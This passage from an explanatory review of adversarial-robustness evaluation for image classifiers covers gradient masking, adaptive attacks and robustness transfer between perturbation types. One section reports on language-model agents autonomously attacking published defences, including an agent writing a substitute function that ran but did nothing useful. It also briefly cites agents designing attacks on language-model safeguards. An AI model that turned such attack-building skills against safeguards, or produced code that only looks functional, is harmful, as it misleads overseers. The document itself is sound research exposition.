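Under AutoAttack, the networks in the first four rows seem more robust with the added component. After the correction, all four are 0.4 to 2.4 points less robust than their base networks. The attacks were not the same for every network, so these gaps don't prove that the added components do harm, but the corrected results show no sign of a benefit.

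Each correction used a different way around the masked gradients. The MeanSparse correction combined Auto-PGD, the first attack in AutoAttack, with BPDA. For the neural ODE, attackers computed Auto-PGD images on the base network and transferred them to the full model. Transfer between separately trained networks is often weak, as the ResNet-50 pair showed, but the base network makes up most of this model. For k-WTA, the lower figure of 7.40% comes from one run of Auto-PGD and 30 runs of the gradient-free Square Attack. It may still be far too high, since a tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.16% on their k-WTA network.

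Errors of this size are rare on the leaderboard. Of its 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks, only the four in the table have a correction of more than half a point. For single networks without such components, extra attacks have lowered the score by at most 0.13 points. On CIFAR-100, a newer attack called MALT lowered the scores of two ordinary adversarially trained networks by 0.01 and 0.06 points. Many networks have had no published attack beyond AutoAttack, so some errors may have gone unnoticed. But AutoAttack seems to be accurate for the kind of network that makes up most of the leaderboard, and much less accurate for networks with additions that interfere with the gradient.

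### How to tell that an attack is failing

A researcher who gets a high score needs to know whether the network is robust or the attack is stuck. The checks below come mainly from Athalye and colleagues and the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues. Most compare two attacks, one of which should do at least as well as the other if the gradients are usable.

- Take more steps. Once an attack has converged, doubling the number of steps should make no difference. If accuracy falls, the attack had not finished, and the earlier score was too high. The designers of k-WTA had used only 20 to 40 steps. When Tramèr and colleagues took 400, the loss fluctuated without steady progress, which pointed to the real problem.
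- Compare one step with many. PGD can correct its course and FGSM can't, so PGD should find more errors. If FGSM finds more, PGD has probably become stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss.
- Raise the budget. A larger budget only adds to the permitted perturbations, so accuracy should keep falling and eventually reach zero. One of the thirteen defences is a generative classifier, which its designers had attacked with a budget of 0.5 on handwritten digits (on a scale from 0 to 1). That is enough to turn every digit into the same grey square, yet their attacks didn't bring the accuracy down to zero.
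- Try an attack without gradients. It has less information to work with, so it should rarely succeed on an image where a gradient-based attack fails. If it often does, the gradients are misleading. Even random noise can serve as a test. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 random perturbations per image.
- Transfer an attack from an undefended copy. The copy should resemble the defended network as closely as possible but have usable gradients. Images computed on an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding to 67%, although the designers' direct attack had left it at 80%. An attacker who knew less had done better, so the direct attack must have missed errors.
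- Look for warning signs in AutoAttack itself. If Square Attack finds many errors that the three gradient-based attacks missed, the score is suspect. RobustBench has a column for AutoAttack scores that may be unreliable, and it flags both the neural-ODE and the k-WTA networks. For many of the older networks, the column says "unknown".

The image-by-image comparison matters because two attacks can leave a network with the same accuracy but succeed on different images, as in the ten-image example. The average accuracy then hides the errors that a gradient-based attack misses and a cruder search finds.

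Each check can miss a weakness. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claim of 40% accuracy. Carlini and colleagues say that gradient-free attacks do badly against defences that make random choices. A failed check shows that the attack needs work, but passing every check doesn't establish robustness. Carlini and colleagues expect some completely ineffective defences to pass every item on their list.

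### Fitting the attack to the defence

An attack can also fail with good gradients if it optimises the wrong objective. One of the thirteen defences, *The Odds are Odd*, tries to detect and reject adversarial examples. It adds random noise to each image and checks whether the network's scores shift more than they would for an ordinary image.

This catches the output of standard attacks, which tends to be abnormal in one of two ways. An attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation stops right at the boundary between two classes, where a little noise changes the answer. An attack that maximizes the loss, such as PGD, goes far past the boundary and makes the network unusually confident in the wrong class. The designers reported detecting 71.4% of adversarial examples.

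Tramèr and colleagues changed PGD's goal from maximizing the loss to making the network's scores resemble those of an ordinary image from another class. The resulting images always fooled the classifier, and the defence detected only 17% of them. When they also averaged over the noise, the detection rate fell to zero. The defence recognized side effects of particular attacks, and an attacker who knew about the defence could avoid those side effects.

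An adaptive attack therefore starts with diagnosing one defence, which is hard to standardise. Tramèr and colleagues identified six recurring themes in their attacks on thirteen defences, such as targeting the most important component or replacing a loss function that doesn't track success. The most common theme applied to seven of the defences. They also found that designers had often reused an adaptive attack that had broken some earlier defence without changing it to suit their own, so it was really another fixed test.

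Incentives make this harder, because the people who know a defence best are its designers, who have just spent months trying to make it work. Carlini and colleagues advise them to change their mindset completely and try as hard as they can to break it.

Adaptive attacks also make scores hard to compare. If one team spends a week attacking defence A and another spends an afternoon on defence B, a lower score for A may only reflect the extra effort. AutoAttack avoids this problem by treating all defences alike, but this causes errors like those in the table.

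### Automating the search

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Since then, researchers have tried to automate both the checks and the attacks.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a software framework that checks for gradient masking before it runs any compute-intensive attacks. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged did have masked gradients. This figure accounts for false alarms but not for the cases of masking that the check misses, which matter more to someone who wants to trust a high score.

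*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents that can read files and write and run code could break published defences on their own. The benchmark contains 51 defence implementations from real research code and 24 that Google had rewritten as exercises for students. The agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the budget. The attack succeeds if accuracy falls below half its clean value.

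The researchers divided the task into four steps, which shows where the agents got stuck. The best agent on real code, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. Its FGSM attack worked on 13 defences and its PGD attack on 11. Some failures had nothing to do with robustness. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that don't exist in that version.

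In other cases, the agent failed to deal with gradient masking. Once, to get around a step without a gradient, it wrote a substitute that returned the sum of the pixel values, which ran without errors but was no use for finding adversarial examples. When the gradients existed but pointed in unhelpful directions, the agent never found the right remedy. It could carry out a standard attack but could not do the diagnosis needed to make an attack adaptive.

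The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, also from 2025, reports better results. A combination of several agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences, and an agent based on the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences by itself. Language models have improved a good deal since then, so today's agents would probably do better.

A perfect score may not be possible, since some of the defences may be partly robust. Mądry's network, for instance, has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. It would count as unbroken because it keeps just over half its clean accuracy.

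*Claudini* (2026), a paper on language-model safeguards, reports that agents designed white-box attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. It proposes this kind of automated research as the minimum test for any defence.

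## Does robustness to one kind of change carry over to another?

Suppose a network has passed every check for gradient masking, and its measured robust accuracy at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm is close to the true value. An attacker can still change a few pixels by a large amount, rotate the image slightly or add artificial fog. Some of the resulting images also lie within the ℓ∞ budget, so the measured accuracy covers them. Researchers have to test the network's robustness to the others separately.

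### How the permitted sets overlap

If no change of up to 8/255 per colour value can fool a network on a CIFAR-10 image, an attack has to change at least one colour value by more than 8/255. The smallest such change in ℓ2 terms alters only one colour value, so its ℓ2 length is the size of that alteration. Robustness at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm therefore guarantees ℓ2 robustness only up to 8/255, or about 0.031. The same argument gives the same limit for ℓ1.

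The region extends much further in other directions, reaching an ℓ2 length of 1.74 (0.031 × √3,072) at its corners, where every value changes by the full 8/255.

| | ℓ2 norm | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Common test budget | 0.5 | 12 |
| Guaranteed by ℓ∞ robustness at 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Test budget as a multiple of the guarantee | about 16 | about 380 |
| Size at the corners of the ℓ∞ region | 1.74 | 96.4 |
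| Change per value if the attacker spreads the test budget evenly | 2.3/255 | 1.0/255 |

An attacker who spreads the ℓ2 or ℓ1 test budget evenly over the image stays well inside the ℓ∞ region. An attacker who changes each chosen value by the same amount can leave that region only by concentrating the ℓ2 budget on 254 values or fewer (about 8% of the image), or the ℓ1 budget on 382 or fewer. At the extreme, an ℓ1 budget of 12 is enough to turn four black pixels white.

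Whether such concentrated changes succeed depends on the network's gradient. The linear estimate of the ℓ∞ margin divides the correct class's lead by the sum of the absolute gradient entries. For ℓ2, the same reasoning divides the lead by the gradient's Euclidean length, and for ℓ1 by its largest entry. Here are two invented gradients with the same sum, each for an image on which the correct class leads by 5:

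| | 0.04 on all 3,072 values | 2.56 on 48 values, 0 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ margin | 10.4/255 | 10.4/255 |
| ℓ2 margin | 2.26 | 0.28 |
| ℓ1 margin | 125 | 1.95 |

Both images survive an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255, and an ℓ∞ test can't distinguish them. The image with the even gradient also survives the usual ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks by a wide margin, while the one with the concentrated gradient fails both. Adversarial training in the ℓ∞ norm penalizes the sum of the magnitudes of the gradient's entries, so it doesn't directly favor an even gradient. The gradients of real robust networks are probably somewhere between these two cases. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that the sensitive pixels of robust networks cluster on the object, which makes concentrated attacks more promising.

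The best degree of concentration may also vary between networks. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) tunes it separately for each robust network instead of reusing the value that worked on a standard one.

### Training on one kind of attack and testing on five

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained ResNet-50s on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Each network trained against one kind of attack, and then faced all five kinds. Three of these limit the ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm. The other two work differently:

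- The JPEG attack changes the numbers with which JPEG compression describes the patterns in small patches of the image, each by up to a fixed amount.
- The elastic attack warps the picture. Each pixel takes its colour from a nearby point, and the displacements vary smoothly across the image.

The researchers used each attack at six or seven sizes, making 32 combinations of attack and size. The attacker always tried to make the model predict a specific wrong class, chosen at random.

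Robustness to elastic attacks carried over poorly to other kinds of attack. Networks trained against elastic attacks were more accurate under those attacks than under the other kinds. Training at the larger elastic settings (4 and above, on a scale from 0.25 to 16) raised accuracy against large elastic attacks but lowered it against every other kind.

Kang's group also compared five pairs of networks, with one network in each pair trained against ℓ∞ attacks and the other against ℓ2 attacks. The ℓ∞ budgets ranged from 1 to 16, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, and each was paired with an ℓ2 budget 300 times as large. In every pair, the ℓ2-trained network was slightly less accurate under ℓ∞ attacks but more accurate under all the other kinds.

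Geometry may explain why ℓ2 training also helps against ℓ∞ attacks. These images have 150,528 colour values, so the corners of the ℓ∞ region lie at an ℓ2 distance of 388 times the ℓ∞ budget. An ℓ2 budget of 300 times the ℓ∞ budget reaches about three-quarters of the way to those corners. ℓ2 training therefore covers much of what an ℓ∞ attacker can do, as well as concentrated changes that the ℓ∞ budget forbids. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, which doesn't obviously account for the better results against warping.

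The best elastic attack is hard to find, and Kang and colleagues were not confident that their search had found it, even with 100 steps. The networks may therefore be less robust to elastic attacks than they seem. That wouldn't affect the finding that elastic training lowered accuracy under the other attacks.

### Attacks the defender did not foresee

The same researchers then built ImageNet-UA (for "unforeseen attacks"), a benchmark for attacks that a defender hasn't trained against (Kang, Sun and colleagues, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, 2019). It combines the ℓ1, elastic and JPEG attacks with three new ones. The attacker controls the parameters of an algorithm that draws fog in the first, and the brightness and direction of snowflakes in the second. The third covers the image with Gabor noise, a striped texture whose orientation and other properties the attacker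 can set.

For each attack in the benchmark, Kang and colleagues add up a network's accuracy at six attack sizes. They divide this sum by the corresponding sum for the best ResNet-50s trained against that attack, and multiply by 100. If a network scores 80%, 70%, 50%, 30%, 10% and 0%, and the ResNet-50s score 85%, 80%, 75%, 65%, 55% and 40%, the result is 240/400 × 100, or 60. The unforeseen-attack score is the average of these results over the six attacks.

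The table gives some of the results for ResNet-50s. Budgets are on a 0–255 scale, and the ℓ∞ score uses the same formula as the others.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Unforeseen-attack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, budget 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
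| ℓ2, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ2, budget 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 50.5 |

Some robustness carries over from ℓ∞ training to unforeseen attacks, but a good deal doesn't. The ℓ∞-trained network scores 42.3, which is three times the standard network's score but less than half of what specialists achieve. Kang's group concluded that current defences provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks, but that seems too harsh given the improvement over the standard network.

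Raising the ℓ∞ training budget from 8 to 16 improves the ℓ∞ score by 6.5 points but lowers the unforeseen-attack score by 4.7. Lower clean accuracy can't fully explain the drop, because the ℓ2-trained network with a budget of 4,800 has the lowest clean accuracy in the table and one of the highest scores against unforeseen attacks. The researchers' explanation is that the network starts to fit ℓ∞ perturbations at the expense of generality. Someone who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would have judged the network with a budget of 16 to be better than the one with a budget of 8.

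Robustness can carry over between kinds of change that look nothing alike. Training against ℓ2 attacks helped substantially against elastic warping, snow and Gabor noise, and against every other attack in the benchmark except fog. Fog may be different because it lowers contrast over large areas, but the benchmark doesn't isolate the cause.

Networks can also become more robust to unforeseen attacks with little gain in ℓ∞ robustness. AugMix, which trains a network on random mixtures of ordinary image edits and uses no attacks, raised a ResNet-50's unforeseen-attack score from 13.2 to 23.2, but its ℓ∞ score only from 2.7 to 6.1. Clean accuracy rose slightly. Training a larger network on about a billion images raised its unforeseen-attack score from 13.4 to 19.0 and left its ℓ∞ score nearly unchanged at 3.0.

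### Rotations and shifts

A person hardly notices if a picture moves by one pixel, but the change can be very large in every norm. If an image consists of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. For an image of CIFAR-10's size, this perturbation has an ℓ∞ norm of 1, which is 32 times the usual budget, and an ℓ2 norm of about 55. Photographs are smoother, but any sharp edge causes a milder form of the same problem.

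Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let an attacker rotate each image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its width and height, or 3 pixels for CIFAR-10. The attacker chooses only three numbers, an angle and two distances, so the researchers could try a whole grid of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 775 combinations per image. The table shows how standard networks performed against the worst combination for each image.

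| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 3% |
| ImageNet | 76% | 31% |

Part of the weakness appears without any attacker. Rotations and shifts chosen at random lowered accuracy by up to 30%.

Engstrom's group also tested networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and concluded that robustness to pixel changes doesn't imply robustness to rotations and shifts. They call the two "largely orthogonal". The damage seemed to add up when an attacker combined both kinds of change, so a rotation can do some of the damage to an ℓ∞-robust network and small pixel changes can do the rest.

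Grid search was much stronger than gradient-based search at finding adversarial rotations and shifts, even on ordinary networks. A gradient-free attack beating PGD is usually a sign of gradient masking, but not in this case, because the loss rises and falls many times as the angle changes. An attacker who follows the slope therefore often stops at a minor peak. Engstrom and colleagues contrast this with the ℓ∞ norm, where PGD's restarts reach similar losses. Anyone who tests a robust network against rotations with a few gradient steps will probably overestimate its accuracy.

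### Recent tests of ℓ∞-trained networks

Talluri reports that ten ℓ∞-trained networks from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard had, on average, 12.3 points lower accuracy over several norms than in the ℓ∞ norm alone. In ℓ1, the worst norm, their accuracy was 23.5 points lower.

The direction of these results is plausible, since an ℓ1 budget allows the most concentrated changes, but their sizes deserve little weight. Talluri lists four or five budgets for each norm but doesn't state which produced the drops. The gap between average and worst-case robustness is 23.5 points in the abstract but 11.2 in the results section. The paper also gives 23.5 as both the mean over ten networks and a single network's drop. The only ℓ1 attack used dates from 2018, so a stronger one might cause a larger drop.

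A weak ℓ1 attack makes robustness seem to carry over to the ℓ1 norm. With the most compute it was allowed, the combination of attacks from Scionis and colleagues matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 test networks in the ℓ1 norm, compared with 10 in the ℓ∞ norm, which hints that AutoAttack has more room for improvement in ℓ1. They also point out that existing benchmarks don't cover sparse perturbations, which change only a few values, so highly ranked networks may have had little testing against them.

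Purifiers, which defend a classifier by cleaning its input images, have produced more optimistic figures. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) describes purifiers tuned only against ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best one kept 65.11% accuracy under an ℓ1 attack with a budget of 12, and 73.57% under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 1, which is twice the leaderboard's budget. A purifier might well generalize better than an adversarially trained classifier, because it tries to restore a natural-looking image whatever the perturbation was. But Talluri's review cites work in which the robustness of diffusion-based purifiers collapsed once the attacker computed the gradients correctly. These scores would have to be confirmed under an adaptive attack before they could count as evidence of carry-over.

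Robustness can fail to carry over even between similar kinds of change. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) laid translucent geometric patterns over ImageNet photographs, much like those in image CAPTCHAs and designed without using gradients. They then fine-tuned three existing ResNet-50s with a pattern on half of the images. The networks learned to cope with patterns of new shapes, scales and rotations, but not with a new colour scheme, even though two of them had seen two colour schemes in training. The researchers suggest that networks learn to ignore shape and colour separately.

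One of these networks came close to human accuracy on a pattern it hadn't trained on, in colours it had trained on. Six people classified 25 photographs at each of four levels of opacity, and averaged above 93% even at the highest. An ordinary ResNet-50 did badly even at the lowest. The exact gap between people and networks is uncertain with so few participants and photographs, but the patterns clearly didn't hide the objects.

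Robustness can fail to carry over even to a different budget in the same norm. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that ResNet-18s trained for one budget perform substantially worse when tested at another. Training for a small budget doesn't prepare a network for larger perturbations, and training for a large one usually reduces clean accuracy unnecessarily.

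### What counts as an equal budget?

A brightness change of 8/255 and a rotation of 10 degrees can't be measured on a common scale. To claim that robustness to one fails to carry over to the other, researchers have to choose a size for each, and that choice can determine the conclusion.

Two researchers can measure the same network correctly and still disagree about whether its robustness carries over to another kind of attack, because they test at different budgets. Suppose, with invented figures, that a network trained on ℓ∞ attacks has 60% accuracy under them at a budget of 8/255. Under ℓ2 attacks, its accuracy is 75% at a budget of 0.25, 60% at 0.5 and 30% at 1. A researcher who tests at 0.25 will report that the network is more robust to ℓ2 attacks than to the attacks it was trained on, while one who tests at 1 will report that it has lost half its robustness.

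Conventions don't settle the matter, because they differ too. *S2O* (2026), which adds a term to adversarial training that depends on the network's weights, reports results for two sets of budgets:

| | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 distance to the corners of the ℓ∞ region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller set | 2/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 0.43 |
| Larger set | 8/255 | 1.5 | 12 | 1.74 |

Every perturbation in the smaller ℓ∞ set is also a permitted ℓ2 perturbation, since even the set's corners lie within the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A network that is robust to the ℓ2 attacks must therefore also be robust to the ℓ∞ attacks. The larger set's corners lie just outside that budget, so the guarantee no longer holds. Whether ℓ2 robustness is certain to carry over to ℓ∞ thus depends on which convention a paper follows.

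Kang's group proposed two rules for choosing a range of budgets. The smallest should be so mild that a network trained against it is about as accurate under attack as a standard network is on clean images. The largest should substantially lower the accuracy even of networks trained against it, or change the images enough to confuse people. For ImageNet-UA, they required the accuracy of networks trained against the attack to be within 3 percentage points of 87% at the smallest budget and below 25% at the largest. They then chose six budgets for each attack so that these accuracies were as close as possible to those for ℓ∞.

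Under this approach, two attacks count as equally strong if they are equally hard for networks trained against them. This is a reasonable convention, but it depends on how well adversarial training works for each attack and how good the attack's search is. If somebody found a better way to compute elastic attacks, the accuracies of networks trained against them would fall and the scale would shift.

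Testing a range of attack sizes at least protects against a misleading result from a single size. In one of the group's tests, an ℓ2-trained network seemed to withstand elastic attacks well at small sizes, and only tests at larger sizes showed that its robustness hadn't carried over. But when the researchers in the earlier study deliberately gave the attacks ranges of unequal strength, the ℓ1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they had in the full results.

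The choice of range of attack strengths matters most when a score reflects only the worst case. Talluri describes an earlier benchmark, MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Under the worst of these, the networks did worse than random guessing. This shows that none of them resists every attack, but the score depends heavily on how strong the strongest attacks were.

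Some findings compare two networks under the same attack, so they don't depend on how the sizes of different attacks are matched. ImageNet-UA tested its standard network and its ℓ∞-trained networks on identical fog, snow and warping, so the rise from 14.0 to 42.3 doesn't depend on how much fog equals 4/255. The same is true of the harm from elastic training, which appeared against every other kind of attack. Talluri's 23.5 points, however, is a difference between accuracies under two different attacks, so halving the ℓ1 budget would shrink it without any change in the networks.

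To judge whether robustness has carried over, it therefore helps to compare the network's accuracy under the new attack with that of a standard network and that of a specialist trained against the new attack. If the network's accuracy is close to the standard network's, almost none of the robustness has carried over. If it is close to the specialist's, almost all of it has, even if both accuracies are low because the attack's budget is large.

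### The same attack on different images

Units also matter when the kind of attack stays the same and the images change. If the contrast of every CIFAR-10 image is halved and a new network is trained on the result, people can still recognize the objects, and the network can be as accurate as the old one on clean images, since it only has to double the contrast internally. But the differences between images are now half as large, while the attacker still has a budget of 8/255. Apart from the limits at black and white, this is equivalent to a budget of 16/255 on the original images. Robust accuracy should therefore fall, although the task, the training method and the budget haven't changed.

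Zimmerli and colleagues cite work in which changes that preserved an image's meaning drastically altered networks' robustness, even when the networks were trained on the changed images. Adversarially trained networks had similar clean accuracies across variants of MNIST and CIFAR-10 but very different robust accuracies. Robust accuracy therefore depends partly on the dataset, so two methods can be compared only if they were trained and tested on the same one.

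These experiments trained a new network for each version of the data. In practice, people more often use an already trained network on new photographs from another camera or country. Researchers often roughly imitate this by adding artificial noise, blur or weather effects to the test images. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) notes that earlier work on networks trained from scratch found only a weak correlation between robustness to such artificial changes and robustness to natural ones.

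Adversarial robustness may not help with natural changes to images. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) tested 55 ImageNet networks under attack and on images from outside the usual distribution. For networks of the same architecture, it found a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness.

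## Which changes mislead the robust network more than the standard one?

In the toy problem with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 sharply lowers the accuracy of the standard classifier but leaves the robust one at 95%. Tsipras and colleagues proved their results for ℓ∞ attackers. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.1 harms the robust classifier far more than the standard one.

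The robust classifier relies only on the strong feature, so the attacker applies the whole budget to it. This moves the feature from y to −0.1y, so the classifier misclassifies every example it previously got right, and its accuracy falls from 95% to 0%.

The standard classifier averages the weak features, so the attacker does best by shifting all of them equally. Shifting 10,000 features by s each has an ℓ2 length of √10,000 × s, or 100 × s, so a budget of 1.1 allows a shift of only 0.011 per feature. This lowers the average from 0.03 to 0.019. Its noise still has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the average is 1.9 standard deviations above zero instead of 3, and the accuracy is 97.1%.

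| | Robust classifier | Standard classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Typical distance to the boundary, ℓ∞ | 1 | 0.03 |
| Typical distance to the boundary, ℓ2 | 1 | 3 |
| Accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 | 95% | 0.13% |
| Accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1.1 | 0% | 97.1% |

The reversal depends on two assumptions. The first is that an ℓ2 attacker has to divide one budget among all the features, whereas an ℓ∞ attacker has a separate limit for each. The second is that the strong feature is small compared with the combined length of the weak signal, which is 3. If the strong feature were ±5 instead of ±1, an ℓ2 budget of 3 would leave the robust classifier at 95% accuracy and reduce the standard one to 50%.

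### Backgrounds and other shortcuts

A defender who expects an ℓ2 attack should therefore avoid relying on one feature. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) showed that doing so can make a network rely more on cues that aren't part of the object. They call a feature "core" if it determines the right answer, and "spurious" if it only tends to occur alongside the core features, as water does with ducks.

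They started with linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the features. The weights limit an attack in the same way as a network's gradient. An attacker with a budget of ε can shift the prediction by at most ε times the largest absolute weight if the budget is measured in ℓ1, the Euclidean length of the weights if it is measured in ℓ2, or the sum of their absolute values if it is measured in ℓ∞.

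Suppose, in an invented example, that a spurious feature almost duplicates a core one. Putting all the weight on the core feature and splitting it between the two give nearly the same prediction on ordinary data, but not the same exposure to attack:

| Weights | Largest shift, ℓ1 attacker | ℓ2 attacker | ℓ∞ attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on the core feature | ε | ε | ε |
| 0.5 on each feature | 0.5ε | 0.71ε | ε |

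Training against ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks therefore favours using the spurious feature as well as the core one. An ℓ∞ attacker can change each feature by the full ε, so splitting the weight between them helps only if the spurious feature has a larger scale. If its values were three times as large, a weight of one-third on it alone would give the same prediction, and none of the three attackers could change that prediction by more than ε/3. Simulations by Moayeri and colleagues, with two core and three spurious features, followed this pattern.

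They then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten trained against ℓ2 attacks and ten against ℓ∞ attacks. One test used ImageNet-9, in which objects from nine broad classes appear on new backgrounds. The researchers compared accuracy on backgrounds from the object's own class with accuracy on random ones. Nine of the ℓ2-trained networks had a larger gap than the standard networks, but only five of the ℓ∞-trained ones did. The ResNet50 trained at an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds were switched to random ones, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet50.

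In another test, Waterbirds, 95% of the training images show land birds on land or water birds on water. Moayeri's group trained only a new final layer for each network and compared its accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds. All ten ℓ2-trained networks and six of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones had a larger gap than the standard network. So the evidence is strong for ℓ2 training, but five or six out of ten is weak evidence for ℓ∞ training, which is more common.

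Adversarially trained networks are less accurate even on ordinary photographs, which could explain a drop on any hard test set. To check this, Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on two other test sets by its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The ratio was about the same for all networks on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and similar damage to the whole picture. It was lower for the adversarially trained networks on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and places. ObjectNet changes the viewpoint as well as the background, so this result can't isolate the role of backgrounds, but it shows a loss beyond the lower accuracy on ordinary photographs.

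Relying on a shortcut can even raise a network's score on a robustness benchmark, if the test images share that shortcut with the training images. Moayeri's group tinted most images from five CIFAR-10 classes slightly red and most from the other five slightly green. Networks trained on these images were more accurate under attack if the test images had the same tints. The benefit grew as the tint became a more reliable cue to the class, and was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images.

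This need not contradict Ilyas and colleagues, who traced adversarial vulnerability to features that adversarial training removes. A feature can be robust in their sense without belonging to the object. A small perturbation can't erase a lake, so a network that stops using fragile details of the duck may well rely more on the water. Moayeri's group also allows that the two kinds of cue may differ.

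It is less clear how much of this reliance comes from adversarial training. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites work on ImageNet in which the training data influenced reliance on spurious features more than the training method did. But *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) builds on the conclusion that adversarial training can make networks less robust to such shifts in the data.

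### Fog and loss of contrast

In the benchmark by Kang and colleagues, fog was the only attack that ℓ2 training didn't help much against. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation based on frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and make up its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves make up the fine detail. Fog and loss of contrast mainly change the low frequencies, and pixel noise affects the high ones much more.

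Yin's group trained the same WideResNet-28-10 architecture in several ways and tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of artificial damage to the CIFAR-10 test images at five severity levels. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels.

| | Standard | Adversarially trained | Trained on random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.3% | 87.3% | 93.7% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% |
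| Loss of contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 57.0% |
| Shot noise (grain) | 67.7% | 82.8% | 92.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| Average of all 15 | 77.3% | 81.0% | 82.9% |

In fog, the robust network is 17 points less accurate than the standard one, and its lower clean accuracy explains only about half of that gap. Fog reduces the robust network's accuracy by 14.6 points from its clean level, and the standard network's by 6.3. Fog is the only one of the 15 kinds of damage that reduces the robust network's accuracy more than the standard network's.

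The evidence that lower contrast misleads the robust network more is weaker. On average, lowering the contrast reduces the robust network's accuracy by about 10 points and the standard one's by 14. But Yin and colleagues quote a result by Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, where adversarial training lowered accuracy at the most severe loss of contrast from 85.66% to 55.29%. These figures must come from a different standard network, since 85.66% at the worst severity is higher than the average in the table. Robust networks may cope with mild losses of contrast but fail at severe ones.

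The last column helps identify the cause. Training on random noise involves no attacks and lowers clean accuracy only slightly, yet the network does slightly worse than the adversarially trained one in fog and much worse at low contrast. According to Yin and colleagues, both kinds of training teach a network to ignore fine detail and rely on low frequencies, which fog disturbs. They got a milder version of the same pattern by filtering out high frequencies before the image reached the network. With the filter, accuracy improved on most kinds of noise and blur but fell to 81.9% in fog and 69.2% at low contrast.

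They also added noise of a fixed ℓ2 length at chosen frequencies. With noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the standard network had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained one. But the standard network already has less than a third of the robust network's error rate on clean images (3.7% compared with 12.7%), so this result doesn't directly confirm that low-frequency noise misleads the robust network more.

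Another experiment suggests that frequency alone doesn't explain which changes mislead a network. Yin's group trained a network on artificial noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Their explanation is that natural images carry most of their information in the low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore high-frequency damage much more easily than low-frequency damage.

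Whether adversarial training helps or harms overall depends on how one combines the 15 results. It raises average accuracy from 77.3% to 81.0%, but it worsens mean corruption error, the usual summary for this test set. That measure divides a network's error rate on each kind of damage by the standard network's and averages the ratios. The robust network scores 1.08, 8% worse than the standard network's 1. The standard network makes few errors when the brightness changes, for example, so the robust network's 13% error rate there gives a ratio of 2.6.

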